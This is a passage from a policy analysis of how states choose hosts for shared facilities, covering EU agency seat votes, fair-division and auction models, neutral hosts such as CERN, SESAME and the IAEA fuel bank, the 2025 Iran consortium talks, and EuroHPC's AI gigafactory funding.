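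Although the governments won, the court held that their ministers had acted as representatives of their states, outside the EU's treaties, and that their choice had no binding effect in EU law. The power to fix a seat belonged to the EU's legislature, which for these agencies meant the Parliament and the Council, where the governments sit. Simoncini (2024), in *Have a seat, but who is the host?*, calls this a fully supranational approach. Amsterdam kept the EMA because Parliament and the Council had named it as the seat in a 2018 regulation.

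The 2017 procedure had therefore produced a political agreement on the location but had no legal power to decide it. Members of a shared facility could make the same mistake if their ministers voted on a host but the treaty gave that decision to a different body. The vote might survive, as it did here, but a losing state would have grounds to challenge it in court, and politicians who have just suffered a defeat at home will usually want to do so.

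### Giving Parliament half the votes

The next new agency was the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which supervises some of Europe's riskiest banks directly. Parliament and the Council agreed on a joint procedure in December 2023. Each would have 27 votes, and the winner would need a majority of the votes cast, or 28 if all 54 were valid. Voting would continue until a candidate won that majority, with no drawing of lots, according to the draft in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the inter-institutional meeting at political level* (2023).

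Nine cities applied, and the vote took place on 22 February 2024. Schickler (2024), in *Frankfurt wins bid to host new anti-money laundering authority*, gives the result:

| City | Votes |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 28 |
| Madrid | 16 |
| Paris | 6 |
| Rome | 4 |

Frankfurt won in the first round with the minimum number of votes needed, according to the European Parliament's *Frankfurt will be the home of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority*. Schickler reports that the governments appeared to have arranged the outcome among themselves and that Frankfurt did not seem to be Parliament's favourite. This was easy to arrange because a city with all 27 of the Council's votes would need only one more from Parliament. The two institutions had the same number of votes, but they would have equal influence only if they were equally united. Because the ballot was secret, the totals can't prove that the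 Council voted as a bloc.

Parliament and the Council changed the rules again for the EU Customs Authority. Under the Council of the EU's *Common Understanding on the process for selecting the seat* (2026), each institution first drew up a shortlist of two cities. If exactly one city was on both lists, it won immediately. Otherwise, the first vote required at least 14 votes from each institution, so neither could impose a city by winning over just one voter from the other. If that vote failed, the threshold became three-quarters of the votes cast, then two-thirds. A simple majority would have been enough only after three repeats of the two-thirds round.

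The high thresholds at the start push the members towards a city with broad support. The low one at the end is meant to guarantee a result, but two finalists could still get 27 votes each, and the text has no tie-break.

On 25 March 2026 both institutions shortlisted Lille and Rome. Lille won the fourth vote by 36 to 18, exactly two-thirds (De La Feld, 2026, *Rome loses, Lille to host the EU Customs Authority*). Italy had now lost three of these contests. This time the opposition Five Star Movement blamed the Italian government's lack of influence, while Forza Italia, a party in the government, thanked its European allies for their support. Neither party criticised the procedure in the reactions De La Feld quotes, and a losing country probably won't show much more acceptance than that.

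These defeats were bearable because the losers had agreed to the rules before they knew the result, remained members with full use of the agency's work, and would eventually have another agency to compete for. A state that loses a contest for a strategic plant may have only the prior agreement, and a promise to accept the result is less reliable when the result is frightening. Voting also doesn't measure how strongly governments feel, since one that badly wants to host has the same vote as one with only a mild preference for hosting.

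### Knaster's sealed bids

Bidding is meant to measure that difference. In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure for people with equal claims to something indivisible, such as heirs to a house. Each writes down what the whole thing is worth to them. The highest bidder takes it and pays the others.

Suppose two equally entitled states value hosting at 120 and 80, in any unit of money. Each is entitled to half of its own valuation, which is 60 for the first state and 40 for the second. The first state hosts, which gives it 60 more than its entitlement, so it puts 60 into a common pot. The second state takes its 40 from the pot, and the two states split the remaining 20 equally.

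| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of hosting to this state | 120 | 80 |
| Half of that value | 60 | 40 |
| Hosts? | yes | no |
| Net payment | pays 50 | receives 50 |
| Final position | 70 | 50 |

Each state ends up with 10 more than half its own valuation. A coin toss would be worth only 60 to the first state and 40 to the second on average, because half the time it would give the facility to the state that values it less. The payment of 50 is a compensation package in cash, but a formula sets the amount, so the states don't have to spend eighteen months bargaining over it.

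A state that bids honestly is guaranteed at least half of what it thinks hosting is worth, whatever the other state bids. If it wins, it pays at most half of its bid, and if it loses, it receives at least that much. This is a strong guarantee for a cautious government because it doesn't require trusting the other side.

Under this rule, a state can profit by bidding dishonestly. With two bidders, the payment is always a quarter of the sum of their bids. If the first state learns that the other will bid 80, it can bid 81, still win and pay only 40.25. If the second state learns that the other will bid 120, it can bid 119, still lose and collect 59.75.

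If both try this at once, the second state wins with its bid of 119 against 81 and pays the first state 50 for a facility it values at 80, leaving it with 30. Each state ends up with less than half of its true valuation, and the facility goes to the state that values it less. Governments spy on one another and leak to newspapers, so sealed bids for a large site might not stay sealed.

### Bidding when the winner harms the loser

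Knaster's procedure also assumes that a loser cares only about the money. Among rivals, a state may care a great deal about which other state wins. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales in which the buyer's ownership harms those who did not buy, by an amount that depends on who the buyer is, and mentions the siting of the European Central Bank as an example.

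They started with the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Russia and the United States had little use for the missiles but feared who else might get them. Both gave Ukraine money or debt relief as it disarmed, in effect paying it not to sell the missiles to another country.

Suppose A and B are rivals and C is a country neither of them fears. If A hosts, A gains 120 and B loses 90. If B hosts, B gains 80 and A loses 70. If C hosts, C gains only 40, but nobody loses anything.

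| Host | Gain to the host | Harm to the rival | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 0 | **40** |

The best host is the state whose own value from hosting, minus the harm to everyone else, is highest. That is C, although C values hosting least.

If A and B used Knaster's procedure and bid only their gains from hosting, A would host and pay B 50 as before. But B would also suffer harm of 90, leaving it 40 worse off than if nobody had built the facility. B would also reject a coin toss between the two, because an even chance of gaining 80 or losing 90 has an expected value of −5.

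An ordinary auction does worse. A would pay up to 190 to host if the alternative were B, because it would gain 120 and avoid a harm of 70. B would pay up to 170 to keep the site from A. If the money goes to an outside seller, A wins at slightly more than 170 and ends up about 50 worse off than if there had been no facility. B pays nothing and is 90 worse off. If C had hosted, neither rival would have gained or lost anything. But C could not win, because it would not bid above 40 and A would pay up to 120 even if B did not bid.

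Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) show in *Strategic Nonparticipation* that in some contests of this kind, a bidder does better by publicly staying out, because taking part would frighten a rival into bidding more. If it stays out, a less dangerous competitor may win. They cite the fight for the mineral water company Perrier, in which the French food group BSN supported a takeover by Nestlé because it feared Italy's Agnelli family more. Governments have made similar calculations when placing facilities in third countries. Staying out does not help either rival in the example above, because the other would outbid C.

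### Votes and auctions among the same three states

A vote can select the host that the auction misses. A prefers C to B, and B prefers C to A, so C would win a straight vote against either one with the other's support. C would also win under the EU's 2017 points system, with three points from itself and two from each rival, for a total of seven. Neither A nor B could get more than six.

Yet the vote would have the same result if the harm to B were only 5. A's net gain as host would then be 115, and choosing C would waste most of the possible benefit. Voting helps members avoid a host that a rival fears, but it doesn't distinguish a serious fear from a slight preference. Members could use a vote to remove the sites that others find threatening and then take bids on the rest, though a government would have a strong incentive to call its competitor's site threatening.

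### Why payments may not rescue the auction

In principle, an auctioneer who knew every value and every harm could choose the right host. Jehiel and colleagues describe a sale that does this while earning the seller as much as possible. In the example, C would get the site and pay 40. A would pay 70 and B would pay 90, each only for the assurance that its rival has not won. The seller collects 200, more than in the ordinary auction, by threatening that if a state refuses to take part, the site will go to the competitor it fears most. States that own a facility jointly have no outside seller to make such a threat, and few would join a project that worked this way.

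They might instead negotiate payments among themselves. Jehiel and Moldovanu found that such deals are usually unstable as long as the seller can make a separate bargain. If everyone agrees that C should host, A can offer the seller more than C would ever pay. If A is to host, B can offer up to 90 to anyone who will stop the sale. The seller would refuse B's money only if A paid at least 90, but that would leave A with a profit of no more than 30, and A would then take B's money to withdraw. In their model, a sale is stable only if the buyer values the object at no less than twice the total harm to the others. That threshold is 180 here, and A values the object at 120.

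Unlike the seller, the members of a shared facility can sign a treaty that forbids moving the site without everyone's consent, so two members cannot move it through a side deal. Requiring unanimity makes it harder to choose a host, but it helps keep the choice in place.

The treaty can't solve the problem of bidders' private information. Jehiel and colleagues also studied bidders who privately know how much they value the object and how much harm they would do with it. The amount a buyer is willing to pay depends on how much it values the object, and it gains nothing by admitting that it is dangerous. The seller therefore can't get buyers to reveal the harm truthfully and has to rely on an estimate of the average. In their model, the seller may sell to a buyer that does more harm than good, or refuse a sale in which the buyer would have gained more than the others lost. For a strategic plant,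 what matters most is how the host would use it in a crisis, which the host itself may not know.

States that expect compensation have the opposite incentive and will exaggerate how much they would suffer. In the example, B's true harm is 90. If B claimed 125, A's hosting would appear to do more harm than good, and A's gain would not cover the compensation. B might be bluffing to get a larger payment or to block the site, and A would have no reliable way to find out.

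Finally, the calculation treats harm as a sum of money, which is reasonable for lost contracts and perhaps for lost prestige. But a government that thinks a rival's plant could make it lose a war may not accept any sum, and it would be foolish to accept payments that the rival could stop after seizing the plant. Entering a very large sum for this harm would correctly rule out both A and B as hosts, but that amounts to a veto. Members who expect to need a veto should write it into the treaty before bidding opens.

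## Hosting in a neutral or third country

When two rivals each fear the other as host, they can look for a third country that neither fears. In the earlier bidding example, such a country was the best host even though it valued hosting least. A *neutral host* is a country outside the main members' rivalry, whether or not it is legally neutral.

### What neutrality takes away from a host

A legally neutral state commits to staying out of other countries' wars and military alliances, as Switzerland has done since the nineteenth century. A neutral host that lent a shared facility to one side in a war would break this commitment. But the host's police, courts and regulators would still have authority over the site, so it could close the facility or take it over for its own purposes.

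A host's legal neutrality can also work against a member. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, because Swiss law bans arms exports to countries at war. A neutral host might treat the output of a strategic plant the same way and cut off a member that had just come under attack.

A host can be acceptable to every member without being legally neutral. Kazakhstan, which stores reactor fuel for the IAEA, belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. Jordan, which hosts a laboratory that Israel and Iran share, is a close partner of the United States. Members accept such a host because it has little reason to use the facility against any of them and will let all of them in. The host keeps all its powers, however, and a new government might use them differently.

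Extraterritorial status comes from a treaty in which the host exempts the site from some of its laws and promises to keep its officials out. Zoryana Vovchok, writing in late 2010 for *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a collection from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that the land remains under the host's sovereignty and that the local police still have to protect it. The host therefore keeps physical control of the site even though it gives up some legal jurisdiction there.

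### CERN's choice of Geneva

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is probably the best-known shared facility in a neutral country. At the first meeting of its council, in May 1952, the founding governments asked for site offers by the end of July, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Switzerland offered Geneva, Denmark offered Copenhagen, France offered Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Netherlands offered the war-damaged area around Arnhem. The Swiss offer arrived first, according to Genève internationale's *Chapter 14*.

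The planners had already drawn up criteria, which Nikhef (2024), the Dutch particle physics institute, describes as seemingly tailor-made for Geneva. But Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, wanted the laboratory in Copenhagen. In early October, the council met in Amsterdam and argued over the four offers for four days. The Dutch representative, Jan Hendrik Bannier, later recalled an "amazing battle". Geneva won, and Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1952) announced that the laboratory would stand on a plateau near the lake.

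CERN's *Where to build?* gives three reasons for choosing Geneva: its central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already in the city. The effect of neutrality is hard to separate from that of the organisations, which it had helped to attract. Denmark and the Netherlands had also been neutral until Germany invaded them in 1940, so Switzerland's advantage was that its neutrality had lasted through the war.

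Copenhagen received a smaller prize, hosting CERN's theorists while the Geneva site was being prepared. In June 1953, Geneva's voters accepted the laboratory in a cantonal referendum by 16,539 votes to 7,332, or 69% in favour. A refusal would have reopened a contest that the council had just settled. Members could avoid this risk by asking each candidate to get approval at home before the choice, as Spain did when its parliament endorsed the Vandellòs bid for ITER.

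CERN is weak evidence about strategic plants, because its founders planned a non-military laboratory and none of them feared that Switzerland would seize it. Swiss neutrality mainly made the choice of site easier to accept for the countries that were not chosen. It did not oblige the laboratory to be neutral. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine. Its member governments made that decision, and the laboratory's location in Switzerland did not protect Russian physicists from it.

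### SESAME and the right to enter

SESAME, in Jordan, is a synchrotron, a machine that circulates fast-moving electrons to produce intense light for examining materials. Lightsources.org's *SESAME* lists the members as Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise the government of Cyprus. Scientists from some members could not have travelled to many of the possible sites.

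Seven of the twelve members of SESAME's interim council offered a site: Armenia, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Oman, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. A smaller group from the council met at CERN in April 2000 to choose. Egypt and Iran withdrew before the final round, and a series of votes put Jordan first by a large majority and Armenia second, according to CERN Courier's *Jordan is first choice for SESAME synchrotron site* (2000).

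One of the main conditions for hosting SESAME was that every scientist in the world must have access to the centre (Einfeld et al., 2004). In Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East*, Herwig Schopper, the first head of SESAME's permanent council, recalls that King Abdullah promised this access early on, along with the land and the money for the building. Schopper says that no other country could have met those conditions. This may be a slight overstatement, since the council had been willing to name a second choice, but it is easy to see why Jordan was ahead, because Israel and Iran would each have had great trouble sending researchers to a site on the other's territory.

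Access to the site mattered more at SESAME than at ITER. A country that helps to build a fusion reactor learns a lot in its own factories, whereas a chemist who wants to use a synchrotron usually has to go there with a sample. The members therefore most needed to limit the host's power over visas, which Jordan could give up with little loss to itself. Jordan's promise could not bind the other governments, however, so any of them may still stop its own scientists from travelling.

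Jordan has taken some part in its partners' conflicts. In April 2024 its air force shot down Iranian drones on their way to Israel. A laboratory can survive such an incident because no member relies on it for anything vital. If SESAME had been making Iran's reactor fuel, the Iranian government might well have decided that Jordan was no longer an acceptable host.

### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium comes closer to a strategic facility. It is a reserve for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel in the usual way, perhaps because a supplier has cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA's 2005 expert group was wary of leaving such a reserve with an existing supplier, but Russia, which is one, has a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia. Russia owns and pays for the uranium there, and World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* puts the stock at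 123 tonnes. Under the agreement, reproduced in Vovchok's collection, either Russia or the IAEA can end the arrangement with a year's notice.

The IAEA wanted to own the uranium in its bank and have a third country store it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments would contribute another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates provided most of the money. When the IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010, UNIDIR recorded only one offer to host, from Kazakhstan, so the members did not have to choose between competing hosts.

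Kazakhstan was a credible candidate. It had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and in 1994 it let the United States remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Ulba plant, where the bank now stands. Ulba had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years, according to NS Energy. But Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant, so it could store the uranium safely without being able to turn it into bomb material.

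Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a host agreement in August 2015, and it took effect in January 2017. The text appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium. Its officials need permission from the IAEA's Director General to reach the uranium, except for safety inspections and emergencies. The local company that runs the store must record and report those visits. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, partly to warn of a forcible seizure.

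Vovchok had expected the bank to be extraterritorial but questioned whether this was necessary or practical, since IAEA inspectors already had immunity for their work. Under the final agreement, Kazakh law instead applies at the bank except where the agreement provides otherwise, a Kazakh company does the work, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. This was probably sensible for a warehouse, because the IAEA would otherwise have needed its own nuclear regulator.

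The IAEA bought the uranium and equipment and pays for transport, but, unusually, it pays Kazakhstan only one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and staff, and it would have to pay for moving the bank if its own breach of the agreement forced the bank to leave. The agreement lasts ten years and then renews automatically for another ten unless either side has given a year's notice.

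### Getting fuel in and out

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed help from neighbouring countries before it could use the bank. Russia signed a transit agreement on 18 June 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *China may act as transit route for new fuel bank*. China signed one on 5 April 2017, which the IAEA called a milestone in bringing the bank into operation. The IAEA still needed a transport contract with Tenex, a Russian nuclear fuel company, which it signed in September 2018 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*). The first uranium arrived in October 2019, almost nine years after the board approved the bank.

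The planned stock was 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, suitable for making fuel for one standard reactor, according to Kazinform's *Kazakhstan IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank receives first batch of uranium*. A country would ask for it only in a crisis, and the crisis might well involve Russia or China. Having two routes helps, because if one neighbour refuses transit, the other can still allow it. But the IAEA gained its independence from Kazakhstan's politics partly by relying on Russia and China, two nuclear powers that sell reactor fuel themselves.

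### Germany's plan for an enrichment plant

In 2007, Germany proposed a more ambitious arrangement, the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, in which a group of states would own a commercial enrichment plant on land that the IAEA administered inside a host country. In *To ensure access to nuclear fuel supply and enrichment services* (2008), Germany promised that the plant would be "protected from any potential interference by the host state or others". Germany wanted a politically stable host with access to the sea and no enrichment plant of its own, according to World Nuclear News' *German multilateral enrichment project up for discussion* (2008). Kazakhstan would not have qualified because it is landlocked.

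Two years later Germany supplied draft treaties, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication datée du 9 juillet 2009 reçue de la mission permanente de l'Allemagne* (2009). The draft host agreement confirms that the plant stands on the host's territory and gives the IAEA less than the sovereign rights over the land that press reports had described. It still transfers far more power than Kazakhstan gave up for the fuel bank.

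| | German draft (2009) | Kazakh fuel bank (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the site | The host's, but IAEA rules override it | The host's, except where the agreement differs |
| Licences and safety inspections | IAEA | Host |
| Entry by host officials | Only with the Director General's consent | The same, except for inspections and emergencies |
| Police at the boundary | Host | Host |
| Unresolved disputes | Three arbitrators | Three arbitrators |

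If the host and the IAEA disagreed about whether an IAEA rule was valid, the rule would apply until the arbitrators decided. The host could not use a lawsuit to stop the plant in the meantime. It also could not let the electricity fail through neglect, because it would have to treat the site's needs as equal to those of its own essential government bodies. But the host would collect taxes from the enrichment company, which would give it a reason to want the project.

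The German draft also restricted everyone else. No state in the group could own a majority of the company. An outside supplier would install and maintain the centrifuges, and the host and the IAEA would need its agreement to enter the areas that held its secrets. The company could enrich uranium only to a low level, provisionally 6%. *Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project*, the IAEA's summary of the plan, states that the plan also aimed to minimise the supplier's influence over the plant's operation. That would have been difficult, since only the supplier could have repaired the machines.

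The draft would have moved powers from the host mostly to the IAEA's Director General, who could refuse any worker and would have to block sales to countries that did not meet the agreed conditions. The IAEA would also have licensed and inspected activities on land that it administered. The draft tentatively proposed separate units for helping the company and regulating it, but this might not have reassured a country that distrusted the IAEA.

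A more basic weakness of the draft is that it requires the host's own authorities to make sure that nobody dispossesses the IAEA of the site. They could protect it from protesters or a local governor, but if the host decided to seize the site, the same authorities would carry out the seizure. Nobody has built such a plant, so no government has yet had to choose between this promise and its own interests.

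### The Iranian consortium

The United States and Iran faced the same problem in the spring of 2025, when Oman was mediating talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The negotiators discussed a regional consortium in which Iran and its Arab neighbours would jointly own an enrichment plant. Iran was willing to consider foreign partners but insisted on enriching uranium in Iran. The United States wanted enrichment there to end, although its proposal reportedly let Iran continue at a low level until the consortium's plant was ready. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal on 4 June.

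Iran could reasonably fear that a share in a plant abroad would turn out like its share in Eurodif, which never supplied it with fuel. If the plant were in Iran, the United States could reasonably fear that the foreign partners would have shares and votes while Iran had the guards and the centrifuges. Dividing the shares differently would not have addressed either fear. Press reports mentioned an island in the Gulf as a possible compromise, but the negotiators would still have had to agree on which country's island to use.

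The timing was also a problem, because under the American proposal Iran would eventually have stopped enriching in return for fuel from a plant that did not exist yet. As in the changeover planned in 1946, one side had to trust the other to carry out the later steps.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks was due, and the United States joined later that month. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran has declared that plant to the IAEA but has not let inspectors see it. By mid-November 2026, Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites.

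The fighting resumed in 2026. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reported in October that Vice President JD Vance wanted a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity to end what was by then a seven-month war. It was unclear what he meant, but a cut is a different demand from moving all enrichment to another country.

Negotiators also have to decide what to do with the uranium Iran has already enriched, and RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal* reports that Kazakhstan has come up as a possible custodian. A stockpile is easier to place than a plant because it needs few staff and produces nothing. But before the 2025 attacks Iran had several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, so Kazakhstan would be guarding material far more dangerous than the uranium in the fuel bank.

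### Whether a neutral host would seize the facility

Supporters of neutral hosting argue that a small country has little to gain from seizing the facility. It is not in a conflict that the facility would help it win, and it may lack the people to run it. Seizing an enrichment plant, for example, would also anger every member at once, including powerful states that are otherwise rivals.

This argument is strongest for a host with few relevant skills, but such a host would look after the facility badly. The IAEA preferred a host with a developed nuclear industry for its fuel bank, because leaking cylinders need people who know how to empty and refill them. It avoided most of the danger by choosing a country that could handle uranium but not enrich it. It would be much harder to find a suitable host for an enrichment plant, because engineers with the skills to help the members could also use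 them for their own government.

A host can also profit from a facility that it cannot use, as Ukraine did from its Soviet missiles. A neutral host might similarly profit without sending in soldiers, by threatening to close a plant or hinting that one rival had made it an attractive offer.

Foreign staff give the host more to lose from an outright seizure. If the host expelled them, it would lose their skills and alert their governments on the same day. The German draft would also have slowed expulsions by requiring the host's foreign minister to approve each one after consulting the IAEA or the person's government. This protection depends on how much the facility needs its staff. A plant with delicate machinery might soon have trouble operating without them, but a warehouse of steel cylinders would not.

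Host agreements help too, though mostly in disputes that fall short of a seizure. Under both the German draft and the Kazakh agreement, the president of the International Court of Justice appoints an arbitrator if the host refuses to name one. The host therefore can't block the case, whereas a Urenco partner could do so by citing its security. A ruling would make it easier for the members to justify sanctions, but they would still have to impose them, and the sanctions might not work. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites despite far harsher pressure than most neutral countries would face.

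### Whether it could protect the facility

The greater danger to a facility in a neutral country may come from a state other than the host. Norway was neutral when Germany invaded in April 1940 and took over the Vemork plant, then the world's main producer of heavy water, which German scientists wanted for nuclear research. French agents had taken the existing stock out of the country a few weeks earlier. The Allies then needed commandos and bombers to stop production, and Norway's earlier neutrality did not deter them from attacking the plant.

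A member can also influence a weak host without invading it. In January 2022 Kazakhstan's president called in Russian-led troops to help suppress violent unrest. The troops left within weeks, and the episode had nothing to do with the fuel bank. But a government that has just relied on a neighbour's soldiers might find it awkward to refuse that neighbour's requests.

Members could station their own guards at the site, but a small force would be the "token" that the American consultants dismissed in 1946, and a large one would look like a foreign base, which a legally neutral country could hardly accept. The French operation in Norway suggests another precaution: making the most valuable part of the facility easy to remove or disable. This would work better for a stock of uranium than for a hall of centrifuges, and it would matter for the neutral data centres that some people have proposed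 for verifying AI agreements. However, the members would have to trust whoever held the means of disabling the site.

### Who pays for a neutral site

Hosting in a third country also sends jobs and spending to a state that may have contributed little. If two rival governments have each promised their voters the facility, both must explain why they did not get it. That may be easier than explaining a loss to the rival, but the members may have to compensate two losing bidders instead of one.

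Jordan and Kazakhstan reduced this problem by paying for much of what they hosted. Jordan provided the land and building for SESAME, and Kazakhstan charges almost nothing to run the fuel store. They presumably thought the prestige was worth the expense. Members can also reserve contracts for their own firms, as they do in ESA, leaving the host mainly the local work.

Hosting in a neutral or third country is much easier to arrange for a warehouse or a medium-sized laboratory than for a very expensive machine. Canada's bid to host ITER might have offered a way to resolve the contest between Europe and Japan, but Canada withdrew because its federal government would not pay for the bid. ITER's host had to cover about half of the construction cost, and few countries outside a rivalry would want to spend that much to settle it.

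## Shared computing sites in the European Union

The European Union is the main working example of states that jointly pay for AI computing and compete to host it. It has paid for many smaller machines and given each contributor time on them, whereas ITER's members had a single reactor to place and two determined bidders.

EU members are not strategic rivals. They share a court and a single market, most belong to NATO, and no government seriously expects Finland or Italy to seize a supercomputer and use it against the others. The EU's experience therefore helps show how to divide money, jobs and computing time, but offers almost no evidence about how to protect a site from its host.

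### How EuroHPC places a supercomputer

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body that pools money from the Union and national governments to buy large computers. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to a EuroHPC briefing. Some participating states, such as Norway and Turkey, are outside the EU.

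For its largest supercomputers, EuroHPC normally follows four steps:

1. It invites offers from *hosting entities*, which are mostly national computing centres. Each centre's government has to promise to pay the national share.
2. Independent experts compare the offers. They consider the cost of buying and running the machine, the building with its power and network connections, and the centre's experience.
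3. The board chooses a centre, and EuroHPC buys the machine and owns it. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running it, including electricity. The host country and any partners it has found pay the rest, and the host provides the building.
4. The EU and the contributing countries receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

The EU has half of the computing time on LUMI, a supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani. Finland and about ten partner countries, including Belgium and Poland, divide the other half according to their contributions. A Belgian scientist can run calculations on LUMI remotely, without having to travel to the site as SESAME's users do.

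The right to use the machine no longer depends on where it stands. As with *juste retour*, states benefit in proportion to what they pay, but this rule is much easier to apply because hours of computing are nearly identical and can go to any country without affecting the choice of suppliers. The host still gets the permanent jobs, engineering experience and physical control of the machine.

### Where the machines are

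*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists 12 EuroHPC supercomputers as deployed, but one of them, Alice Recoque in France, will not arrive until 2027, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful computers in the world. Finland, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Czechia and Bulgaria also host machines.

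EuroHPC also oversees 19 AI factories, centres that use supercomputers to help researchers and companies develop AI. Germany, Spain and Poland have two each. The other 13 are in Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, France, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*.

There are also 13 "antennas", national centres that connect local users to an AI factory in another country. Ireland's antenna works with the factories in Luxembourg and France, and Switzerland's with those in Finland, Italy and Sweden. Antennas are cheaper than factories because they do not require buying a supercomputer, so the EU can award many of them to countries that do not get a factory.

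### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU could spread the machines this widely because a medium-sized supercomputer is still useful for most research. But developers of the largest AI models need far more chips working together. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for three to five "AI gigafactories", each with 100,000 AI chips.

By the June deadline, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories initiative, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). These were early proposals, not firm bids. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU raised the number of planned sites to seven after this strong response.

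The governments first had to change EuroHPC's legal basis, because its existing rules could not support facilities as large as the gigafactories. The Commission proposed the change in July 2025, and it took effect on 20 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, a consortium of companies builds and runs each gigafactory, and public bodies may join the consortium.

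The EU contributes much less than it does for a supercomputer. It pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing hardware, and one or more states must at least match that. If the EU and the states each pay 17%, public money covers about a third of the hardware cost. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building and the electricity.

The regulation gave the EU a choice between owning its share of the hardware for at least five years and promising to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose to buy time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. A contributing state will therefore have a contract with the operator instead of a share in a publicly owned machine.

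This is a little like Iran's claim on the output of Eurodif, but much safer. EuroHPC plans to pay in instalments over about five years instead of in advance, so a government that stopped receiving computing time could stop paying for it. The regulation also sends disputes over each site's agreement to the EU's Court of Justice instead of the host's courts.

A contributor entitled to 17% of a gigafactory's time has the equivalent of the whole facility for 62 days a year. But a developer training one very large model may need most of the chips at once, while other customers are using them. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the operator has to provide that many chips together only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. This is a weakness in the contract, because a government that wanted to train its own frontier model could have plenty of hours but have to wait to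 use them together.

### How much of the €30 billion is real

EuroHPC opened the call for gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It divided the seven sites into two groups, or lots, with different minimum sizes and payments.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
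| Further EU payment per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The chip numbers are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model, so a consortium that buys faster chips needs fewer. Only the three large projects have to reach 100,000 chips, and only in the second phase, although ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the gigafactories would have at least that many.

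The Commission estimates that the programme will attract more than €30 billion, including at most €10 billion of public money (Creatives Unite, *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*). The EU's share is €1 billion in the first phase (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million) and could grow by €4 billion in the second. Matching payments by the states would bring total public funding to €10 billion.

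Only the first €1 billion is a firm EU commitment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs governments' agreement. The states are supposed to match the first €1 billion, but in November 2026 some of them had not completed their commitments. The secure public money is therefore between €1 billion and €2 billion.

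Even if governments agree on a generous budget, the EU may not pay the full amount. Because of the 17% limit, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on hardware to receive €1 billion, but EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A €5 billion project would receive less than €850 million, because it could not spend its whole budget on hardware. For all seven sites to receive their maximum, the consortia would have to spend €29.4 billion on hardware, leaving hardly any of the €30 billion for buildings and power lines.

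### What a host government has to promise

A government that wants a gigafactory has to promise money before it knows whether it will get one. In guidance published before the call, EuroHPC JU explained that the promise is binding if the experts choose a site anywhere in that country. The government must at least match the EU's payment, though it may set an upper limit. Several states can share the cost. In one of EuroHPC's examples, two states pay €120 million and €80 million to provide the €200 million of national money for a large site.

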